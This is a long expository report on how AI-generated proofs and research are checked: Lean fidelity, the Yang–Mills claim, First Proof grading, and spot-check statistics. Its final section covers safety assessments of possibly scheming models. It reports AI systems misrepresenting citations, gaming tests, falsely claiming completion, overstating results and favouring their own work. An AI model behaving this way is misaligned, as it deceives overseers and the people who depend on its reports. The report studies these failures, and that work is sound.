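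Not every added hypothesis is a mistake. A theorem by Moudafi and Oliny concerns a method that produces a sequence of points. Their proof says that successive points get closer and closer together "by hypothesis", but the printed theorem doesn't list that hypothesis. Bai and colleagues counted the Lean version as faithful because it adds the hypothesis the proof relies on. This rule is reasonable, but a "faithful" translation can then be weaker than the printed theorem, and readers who know only the printed version should be told when this happens.

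Humans have checked very little of EconCSLib. Its 20 complete papers contain 704 statements to review, and by July 2026 people had reviewed only ten, all in one paper. The reviewer marked two of the ten "uncertain" because they relied on shared definitions that the reviewer could not vouch for. Garg acknowledges how little has been checked and calls human checking the main bottleneck. So "formalized" in EconCSLib currently means that Lean has checked the proofs and a language model has checked whether the formal statements match the paper.

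### Errors in the original papers

Lean doesn't accept proofs with gaps, so translating a paper into it is also a way of reviewing the paper. *PaperFormalizer* reports that five of the seven results in a paper by one of its own developers were false as printed. That paper estimates how much a treatment changes an outcome in extreme events, when an unobserved random influence is very large. Its main formula assumes that, among people with the same known characteristics, the treatment they receive is unrelated to the outcomes they would have under each possible treatment. The proof needs this to hold after accounting for the random influence as well, which doesn't follow from the assumption.

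In simplified form, the system's counterexample uses a coin to decide who is treated and a random influence of size W. Without treatment, everyone's outcome would be 0. With treatment, the outcome is W for people in the treated group. For people in the untreated group, it would be another number with the same distribution as W but close to 1 whenever W is large. The two groups look identical as long as one ignores W, so the paper's assumptions hold. But in extreme events, treatment has a large effect in the treated group and would have almost none in the untreated group. The formula uses only the treated group's outcomes and gives an effect of 3/2, while the true average over both groups is 3/4.

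The authors kept the formula and added the missing conditions. Three of the other false results inherited the formula's error, and their proofs had further errors. The fifth, a lemma about estimating how heavy a distribution's tail is, was wrong for separate reasons. The repairs changed some of the rates at which the estimates improve with more data. Lean checked all seven results in their revised form, with one rate from another paper left as an assumption. In a second paper, all 12 results passed as printed. In a third, 15 of 29 results needed some revision, and the system refuted two minor ones that could not be repaired.

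Garg found no fatal errors in the EconCSLib papers, but he found many small ones. One bound seems to lack a factor of 2, which doesn't affect the main conclusion. According to another theorem, the variance of a product's rating strictly decreases under certain conditions. This fails for a product that everyone or no one likes, because its ratings never vary. Some theorems were true but had incorrect proofs, so the model had to find new ones. Garg wonders whether each of these errors deserves a published correction, since that standard might produce more corrections than the field can handle.

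These results make a good case for having authors formalize their own work. They don't give an error rate for published papers, because the developers chose the papers, mostly from their own work. Also, an error in the formal version is an error in the paper only if the translation is right. Buzzard had another company's tool check an AI-written summary of some standard theory, and the tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the summary's claims. The error was in the summary's description of the standard construction, not in the theory itself.

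### Fields that lack the necessary libraries

Mathlib is strongest in pure mathematics, and a paper in another field may need definitions that nobody has written. The four partially formalized papers in EconCSLib illustrate the gaps as of July 2026. Two need results from computational complexity, one needs a theory of events that arrive at random times, and one needs a convergence theorem for an optimization method that uses random samples. Probability with continuous quantities was possible but laborious, and two papers that relied on it took more than 100,000 lines each.

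Formal libraries have gaps in pure mathematics too. The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, gives a condition for a three-dimensional space to be topologically a sphere. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that Mathlib lacked much of the geometric analysis the proof requires, and that the parts formalized elsewhere were scattered across separate projects.

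When a result is missing, Garg has variously waited for someone else to formalize it, assumed it, proved it, or found a way around it. Proving it gives the strongest theorem but usually requires new definitions, each of which can fail to capture the intended meaning. Bai and colleagues built a supporting library of 48,005 lines, largely from a standard textbook. EconCSLib's probability library has more than 76,000 lines, and no person has validated its definitions. In a rival project of the same name, by Bei and colleagues, human experts write the main definitions and statements, and models write only the proofs. This is slower but leaves less to check afterwards.

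Researchers can avoid translating a paper into Lean by writing it after Lean has checked the proof. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) presents AutoOPT, a system that designs methods for minimizing functions. It first computes the best method numerically for a given type of problem. A language model then guesses the general formula and a proof, Lean checks the result, and people interpret it and write it up. The system produced two new convergence theorems, both checked in Lean. The researchers approve each stage, but they still have to understand the formal statement well enough to describe it correctly in the paper.

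### The Yang–Mills announcement

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a result titled "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model". Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of quarks and the force that binds them, and the Standard Model covers all the known particles. Both build on a type of theory that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists routinely calculate with these theories, but nobody had shown that they exist as exact mathematical objects in four dimensions.

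The announcement included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which has the force but no quarks, exists. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes this as a subproblem of the larger result. This was the part with a finished Lean proof, so the theorem Lean had checked was much narrower than the title. It concerns the theory that remains as the approximations become finer and finer and the space grows without limit. It doesn't establish the mass gap, a minimum energy for any disturbance of empty space, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem also requires.

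OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five theorists chaired by the physicist David Gross. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on November 3 that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof agreed with standard usage. They released the code later that month, with a validation and an assessment.

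In its November 25 summary, the committee said that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. They wrote that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

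A theorem of this kind can be too weak. If it states that "there is a quantum field theory with the following properties", those properties have to single out Yang–Mills theory. The usual axioms aren't enough, because theories in which particles never interact satisfy them too, and physicists have understood those theories for decades. Deciding whether the list is specific enough takes knowledge of physics that isn't built into the kernel.

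Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects to how OpenAI presented the result. The announcement described the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory as part of the Clay problem. But the official description of that problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs based on compactness unless other arguments establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded type.

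A compactness argument shows that some selection from a series of approximations converges to a limit, but it may reveal little about what that limit is. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, taking every second term gives a limit of 0 or 1, depending on where one starts. The committee's stronger tests partly answer this concern because they address whether the limit is Yang–Mills theory, but they don't establish the mass gap. Jaffe sits on the committee, so it is very unlikely to have overlooked the exclusion.

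Woit also complained that the committee had released nothing to support the claims in the title about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model. The committee published the remaining material on November 25, but marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of. The first of these objections is about the formal theorem, the others are about how far the announcement went beyond it, and none is about whether the Lean proof is valid.

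### Who can judge whether the statement is right

To judge fidelity, a person must know what the theorem is supposed to mean and be able to read Lean. The four experts who checked the optimization papers could do both, but few people can. Garg knows exactly what his own papers mean, yet finds it hard to tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, matches what was meant in one paper. PaperFormalizer helps by linking each hypothesis in Lean to the matching phrase in the paper and by presenting its questions in ordinary language. The author then depends partly on a language model's account of the Lean code.

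Most users will therefore rely on an LLM judge, which brings back the original problem, but on a much smaller scale. One EconCSLib paper has 125,744 lines of Lean and only 23 statements to compare. Comparing two versions of a statement is also easier than finding a gap in a long proof. But the judge can still make the same mistake as the model that wrote the translation. EconCSLib uses the same kind of agent to translate and judge, and Garg, who co-wrote the earlier study of correlated errors in language models, names this as a weakness.

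A judge from another company may help less than hoped. Bai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each translate the same 81 statements from three papers. Each model got 80 right, and both mistakes were in the same paper, the one with the Kadec–Klee remark. Two mistakes are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit what larger studies have found about shared errors.

A better use of models is to have them prove things about the statement. They can construct an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which rules out the impossible functions described earlier. They can also prove that a new definition of convexity accepts the function x² and rejects −x², or derive a consequence that the real theorem should have. Lean checks each of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the model's opinion. The Yang–Mills committee's stronger tests served the same purpose. Someone who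 understands the theorem still has to choose the tests, since a wrong statement can pass a weak one.

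## Human referees and spot checks: the First Proof tests

Most of the tests described so far treat a human expert's verdict as the right answer. But experts miss errors too, and a hard proof can take them hours or days to read. The First Proof project, in which mathematicians grade AI-written proofs of new research results, has published an unusually full record of the grading.

### Problems with unpublished answers

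First Proof collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. The contributors therefore know a correct solution to each problem, and that solution cannot be in a model's training data or online.

In the first round, held in February 2026, the organisers posted ten lemmas from their own papers and gave anyone a week to prove them. Howlett reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Nobody graded the proofs formally or checked how much people had helped the models. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people at OpenAI picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. Moskowitz notes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers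 found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which ended in June. For this round, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited referees. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had refereed. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had failed on all ten in half-hour trials, so the set was probably harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas would be.

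Four systems then had 24 hours to solve the problems without human help. Three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used without a harness.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions, which they knew only by random animal names. Two or three referees read each solution and chose among four grades, and the editors then settled on a single verdict for each.

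| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreement is about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the approach |

An error called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee was confident that any competent specialist could fix it and saw no need to check the fix. Referees could not grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

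| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and faults also disrupted Momus's runs. If the top two grades count as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, says in Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) that the three unsolved problems tended to be further from published work.

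If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent about one and a half person-days on each solution, and no solution was longer than 12 pages. In terms of OSVerify's review-cost formula, they read about 2.3 solutions for each one that passed. Unlike journal referees, they could compare the AI proofs with one another and with the contributor's own solution. Even with this help, some correct proofs took hours to decipher, according to Moskowitz. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10.

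The referees' longest debate was over ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, which concerns matroids, an abstract model of independence among things such as vectors. The proof relied on a "fact" presented as being in the literature, but one of the two citations for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, and the final verdict was rejection.

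Other disagreements were milder. One referee considered ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 flawless, while another asked for minor changes to the wording. A referee also questioned a step in one of Moonshot's proofs, but the step turned out to follow from a textbook formula. In the first two cases, the referees agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much the defects mattered.

### An error hidden in a citation

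ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 5 contains the best example of a hard-to-find fault. The problem concerns an equation for a quantity that spreads out along a line, like heat in a thin rod, while random noise disturbs it everywhere. The quantity also gets a sharp push wherever it equals zero. The contributors asked whether such a system can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution over its states that doesn't change over time.

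ChatGPT claimed a complete proof that there is only one equilibrium. The proof depended on a condition holding from every starting state: if the equilibrium gives a set of states probability zero, the system must have no chance of being in that set at a random later time. ChatGPT called this the "key point" and cited a published result for it. But that result covers only *almost* every starting state, which allows exceptions as long as the equilibrium gives them probability zero in total.

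A light switch that nobody ever touches shows why the exceptions matter. "Always on" is an equilibrium. The condition holds if the switch starts on, because it stays on. The condition fails if the switch starts off, but this equilibrium gives "off" probability zero, so the condition still holds for almost every starting state. However, "always off" is also an equilibrium, and the exception is its only state.

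All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. The conclusion was true, so readers could not have detected the error by checking the conclusion alone. ProofCouncil proved the same conclusion with a new approach, and the referees rated that proof essentially flawless.

### Why AI errors are harder to spot than students' errors

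After the first round, the organiser Mohammed Abouzaid told Howlett that the models made mistakes one would hardly expect from anyone who knew what all the words meant. Referees can normally move quickly through the routine parts of a student's proof, because a student who uses a field's technical terms correctly has probably learned its standard theorems too. This is a less reliable guide with a language model, which can write like a specialist and still get a basic fact wrong.

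Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who isn't one of the organisers, said that students make errors but aren't trying to, whereas the models are "not very honest". They may cite a theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. This need not involve any intent to deceive. ChatGPT's instructions in the second round were not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged it to present gaps as finished steps.

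The referees in the second round noticed that AI proofs treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. All five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures fit this pattern:

- **Problem 3:** It attributed two key lemmas to papers that don't contain them. A slightly weaker version of one would settle an open conjecture.
- **Problem 4:** It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem from a paper by the problem's contributor, which contains no such theorem.
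- **Problem 5:** It cited the "almost every" result as if it covered every starting state.
- **Problem 8:** It covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph about standard arguments.
- **Problem 10:** It cited a paper in place of the main technical result and didn't explain how to apply it.

It's unclear whether web access makes models more reliable. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a mathematician who contributed a problem, reports that models without web access invented references during preparations for the second round, but their proofs seemed more likely to be correct.

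Several of the rejected solutions were labeled as partial, which saves a referee from hunting for the gap. The third round, in October 2026, rewarded this by scoring correctness from −1 to 1 and giving zero to a blank or an admitted partial result. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring took account of the burden of reading a wrong proof. If a wrong proof loses a full point and a right one earns a full point, a system should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong.

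ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and MerLean four. Every submission from Humanize, which ran on an open model, contained major errors, First Proof (2026) reports. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, submitted solutions to only five problems, and three of them passed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil's new version combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

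The problems and scoring differed from the second round's, so the results don't measure progress precisely. But if nine proofs in ten are right, a referee has to read about ten to find a wrong one. Reading them is still not easy, since a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

### How much do human referees miss?

First Proof didn't measure how many errors its referees missed, because nobody planted errors or rechecked the verdicts. The experiments cited by Liu and Shah and the false rectangle proof in OSVerify's tests show that referees do miss some.

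In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 manuscripts from Nature-family journals. The ratings took 469 hours. The study gives a rough idea of how much one referee finds.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
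| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers scored between the best and worst human referees on correctness. They did better on the combined measure, but they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a stricter test for the AI reviewers, but it may also have helped them by giving them a reason to leave out weak points.

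Only 26% of one referee's criticisms had a counterpart in another referee's review of the same paper. If the two had searched independently for the same set of problems, this would mean a referee finds about a quarter of them. The detection rate for errors may well be higher, because editors choose referees with different expertise and many criticisms are suggestions rather than reports of errors. Still, the figure is a good reason not to treat one referee's review as a complete check.

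A single AI reviewer matched 27% of a human referee's criticisms, about the same as a second human did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched none made by humans, and 82% of those were correct. But AI reviewers repeated one another more than people did. The same criticism appeared in 21% of the pairs formed from two AI reviews and 3% of those formed from two human reviews, although the AI reviewers' shorter lists account for part of that gap.

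Even the scientists' ratings are an imperfect standard. When two of them rated the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time. Verdicts on whole papers vary more. In the NeurIPS test with two committees, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The AAAI-26 conference pilot also suggests that people and AI reviewers notice different things. Biswas and colleagues report these answers from reviewers and chairs:

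| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It missed points a human would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

Like the surveys of PAT's users, these answers are opinions, not detection rates. The last row suggests the extra concerns seldom mattered much, or that the reviewers gave them little weight. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI review raised important points the human reviews had left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

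### The arithmetic of spot checks

Checking a short proof takes a day and a half, so experts can't read everything AI produces and may have to check a sample. They can learn a good deal about a large batch of results from a sample, but very little about any one proof.

If 5% of the results in a large batch are wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An expert who checks 60 random results and finds them all sound can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random results are all sound, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with the same confidence.

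| Error rate to rule out | Sound results needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the expert recognises every error. If the expert recognises only half of them, finding no errors in 60 results shows only that the error rate is below about 10%.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with claimed full or partial solutions in OpenAI's October release, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. That leaves about 216 without one. At First Proof's pace, checking 60 of those would take about 90 working days. Even if all 60 were sound, the 216 could still include about nine wrong results. OpenAI repaired 14 of its proofs within days of the release.

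A single proof is much harder to check by sampling, because one bad step can ruin it. If one of a proof's 200 steps is fatally wrong, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of reading the bad step, and a 5% chance of catching it if they recognise such errors half the time. A reader who recognises every error would have to read 190 steps for a 95% chance of finding it.

Even a reader who checks all 200 steps has only a 50% chance of catching the bad step if they recognise half of the errors. A second reader with the same skill would raise that chance to 75%, but only if the two miss errors independently. The same condition applies to repeated AI passes.

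### Letting AI choose what to check

AI reviewers can make a spot check more efficient by flagging suspicious steps. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 20 of a proof's 200 steps, and those 20 include the fatal one 60% of the time. An expert who reads only the flagged steps and recognises every error will find the fatal step 60% of the time, compared with 10% for 20 steps chosen at random.

The other 180 steps remain unread, and in 40% of flawed proofs the fatal step is among them. If 30% of the proofs are flawed, a proof whose flagged steps are all sound still has about a 15% chance of being wrong. If the 20 steps checked were chosen at random instead and were all sound, the chance would be about 28%.

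Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, give a small example of how flags can miss flawed proofs. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the first-round problems. Each proof relied on an important claim with no valid justification. Their tool searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked another model whether the claim needed support. The five flags it confirmed were all correct, but it flagged only four of the eight proofs.

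The tool missed flawed proofs that used no such phrase, such as those where the model applied a real theorem without meeting its conditions. ChatGPT's misuse of the "almost every" result is a similar error. All of the tool's flags were confirmed, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because there were no sound proofs for it to flag wrongly.

Experts can look for such misses by also reading a few unflagged steps at random. Reading five steps reveals almost nothing about one paper, but reading five in each of 100 papers gives a sample of 500. Even if all 500 were sound, up to about 0.6% of the unflagged steps could be bad. At 180 unflagged steps per paper, that is an average of about one bad step per paper. Random reading can therefore reveal that an AI reviewer misses many errors, but not that it misses almost none.

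An expert can also choose what to check without any flags. Someone who knew which step was hard and read it and its citation first would probably have found all five of ChatGPT's failures in the second round. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses both methods. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), he describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't rely on their agreement alone.

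### The burden on experts

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. They call the release "industrial pollution" and expect human attention to run out before anyone has separated the good results from the bad.

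At First Proof's pace, reading all 722 manuscripts once would take one person about 1,100 working days, or roughly five years. The whole profession could manage that, but only a few specialists can judge any one of the papers, and the manuscripts may be longer than First Proof's 12 pages. Producing more of them is also cheap, since Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Lean can do much of the work of checking that the theorems are true, but it can't do the reading and reuse that DeMillo and Lipton describe.

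Henry Cohn makes a related argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), an essay on Terence Tao's blog. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the work that a quick solution leaves for later. Cohn argues that the main purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that answers are useful but secondary. He also argues that mathematicians can't simply supply answers to people who need them, because people who lack the necessary understanding can't work out what to ask. If understanding is the main purpose, experts still have to find out why a theorem is true and what else follows from it, even after it has passed every check.

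## Claims that cannot be stated formally: safety assessments in alignment research

A proof is either valid or not, even if referees need days to find out. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, often ends in a vaguer claim, such as that a new model is safe to deploy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that if AI does much of this research, careful people could approve a dangerous model.

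### How the plan could go wrong without sabotage

In one plan for assessing AI models, the current model, Agent N, helps human researchers study its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The estimates also have to be calibrated, so about 1% of the models given a 1% risk of scheming should turn out to be scheming.

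This plan fails if Agent N is scheming and sabotages the work, or if nobody finds a way to align Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues set both problems aside and focus on a case where every agent does its job. The assessment still contains serious errors, but neither people nor agents notice them, so the developers believe they have succeeded.

They argue that such errors are likely because so much of the work is "fuzzy". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without defining what a bus looks like. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgement of the result is systematically wrong.

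Many tasks in alignment research are of the hard kind because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't safely give a model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Instead, they measure proxies, such as how honestly the model answers test questions, what probes of its internal activity reveal, or how a method works on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge from these proxies how the model will behave after deployment.

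Suppose a study reports that a model answered 980 of 1,000 test questions honestly. (The study is invented.)

| Question about the study | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Is 980 out of 1,000 equal to 98%? | Arithmetic |
| Does the code still give 980? | Running it again |
| Were those 980 answers honest? | People marking them, with some disagreement |
| Did the model behave well because it recognised the test? | More experiments, which also need interpreting |
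| Will it be honest after deployment? | Judgement, until developers deploy it |

Tools that recompute numbers and rerun code help with the first two questions. Lean could check a theorem about the margin of error. But nobody knows how to define "this model isn't scheming" in terms of the model's billions of parameters, so there is no formal statement to prove.

Panels of models can give an opinion on the last two questions. But the models on the nine-judge panel shared many errors even on short questions with known answers, and here there is no answer key to reveal them. Adding human referees doesn't solve the problem either, because if most researchers find the same weak argument convincing, most of the added referees will approve it too.

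A task that looks well defined can still depend on a choice that is hard to specify. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what happened when the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Recomputing the numbers in such a write-up wouldn't expose the mistake, because they can all be correct. In a safety test, a model that ran out of tokens before doing anything harmful might count as well behaved.

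### Why experience may not correct the mistakes

Repeated testing can correct a field's mistakes even when its researchers have judged the evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium through which 19th-century physicists widely believed light travelled, although the evidence for it was poor. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give up the idea. Repeated testing works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and Bowkis and colleagues think it may fail in alignment. The test that exposes a wrong safety assessment could be the deployment of a scheming model, which might do irreversible harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

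This worry applies mainly to future models. Researchers can test their methods safely on today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because their intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. But a method that works on these models may fail on a more capable one.

Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. One reason is that agents make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that people may feel pressed to review it quickly. Later, agents may invent the measures of alignment as well as the methods that optimise them, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every study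 that used it. Some solutions may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

These are predictions, and the paper doesn't measure how often reviewers miss such errors, but it cites evidence that AI work becomes less trustworthy on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. First Proof's referees similarly found that AI proofs treated the hardest steps too briefly.

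### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be badly wrong when most of the studies behind it are sound, because combining them can introduce errors. Suppose ten studies each suggest that Agent N+1 is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the 10% risk comes from a single assumption that all ten share, that probability is 10%.

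In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers all assume that the "persona selection model", a framework for understanding agents' behaviour, is correct. Each paper may state its own uncertainty correctly. The error comes from treating the papers as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The effect on an assessment can be very large. Suppose the developers initially see a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming model passes any one test 30% of the time. In the second row of the table, there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw, such as being easy to recognise, that lets a scheming model pass all of them.

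| Chance that the model is scheming | After 1 passed test | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 7% | about 1 in 700,000 | practically zero |
| Tests with a possible shared flaw | 7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

In the second row, another 90 tests hardly reduce the risk. To bring it below 2.4%, the researchers would have to examine the shared assumption or find a test that doesn't depend on it.

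Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They used data from years of rising house prices to estimate how often mortgages would default together. As a result, they badly underestimated how many would default at once when prices fell, and more data from the same years would not have corrected the error.

Comparing studies two at a time can miss correlations between their errors. Suppose three studies each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. The errors in any two studies look independent, but all three are wrong together 25% of the time instead of 12.5%. Correlations can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

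Safety engineers sometimes draw a network that shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions. The network makes known connections easier to handle, but it can't include one that nobody has noticed. Basing the assessment on a few key papers leaves fewer connections to consider, but if an agent picks the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement of what matters.

### Revising until the reviewer approves

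Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes a flawed draft 5% of the time. An agent submits the draft 20 times, revising it between submissions without removing the flaw. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the draft passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the reviewer could wrongly pass only about 0.26% of flawed drafts.

Real outcomes wouldn't be independent. A reviewer who has spotted the flaw once will probably look for it again, but an agent that reads the objections can rewrite the passage that revealed the flaw.

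Revision also changes which errors remain. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 arithmetic errors and 100 conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. On each reading, the reviewer catches 90% of the arithmetic errors and 10% of the unsupported conclusions, and the authors fix whatever is caught.

| Stage | Arithmetic errors | Unsupported conclusions | Share the reviewer will catch next |
|---|---|---|---|
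| First draft | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one review | 10 | 90 | 18% |
| After two reviews | 1 | 81 | 11% |

The number of errors in the papers falls from 200 to 82, but nearly all of the remaining errors are the kind that this reviewer is bad at catching. Someone who knows only that the reviewer catches half the errors in first drafts will trust its final approval far too much.

Training an agent on reviewers' approval goes further because it changes what the agent writes next time. Reviewers penalise arithmetic errors, so the agent learns to avoid them. They rarely penalise unsupported conclusions, which may even win approval by making a result look more impressive. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure and warn that it could make errors steadily harder to spot. A second reviewer that played no part in the training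 would help, as long as it had different weaknesses.

### Models that prefer their own work

A model is a particularly poor reviewer of its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six recent models that attempted Epoch's tasks met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch set the standard and graded the work, so its staff may slightly favour their own way of doing things, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result.

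Better models may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones favoured their own output as much as the others did, and sometimes more. Even a capable judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Owen and Bye could detect the overstatement because they had a number to compare the write-ups with. Reviewers have no such number when they assess a claim about a model's safety after deployment.

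This bias would do the most harm when an agent chooses which studies the assessment should rely on. Removing the authors' names might not be enough, because models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues.

### Training agents to judge better

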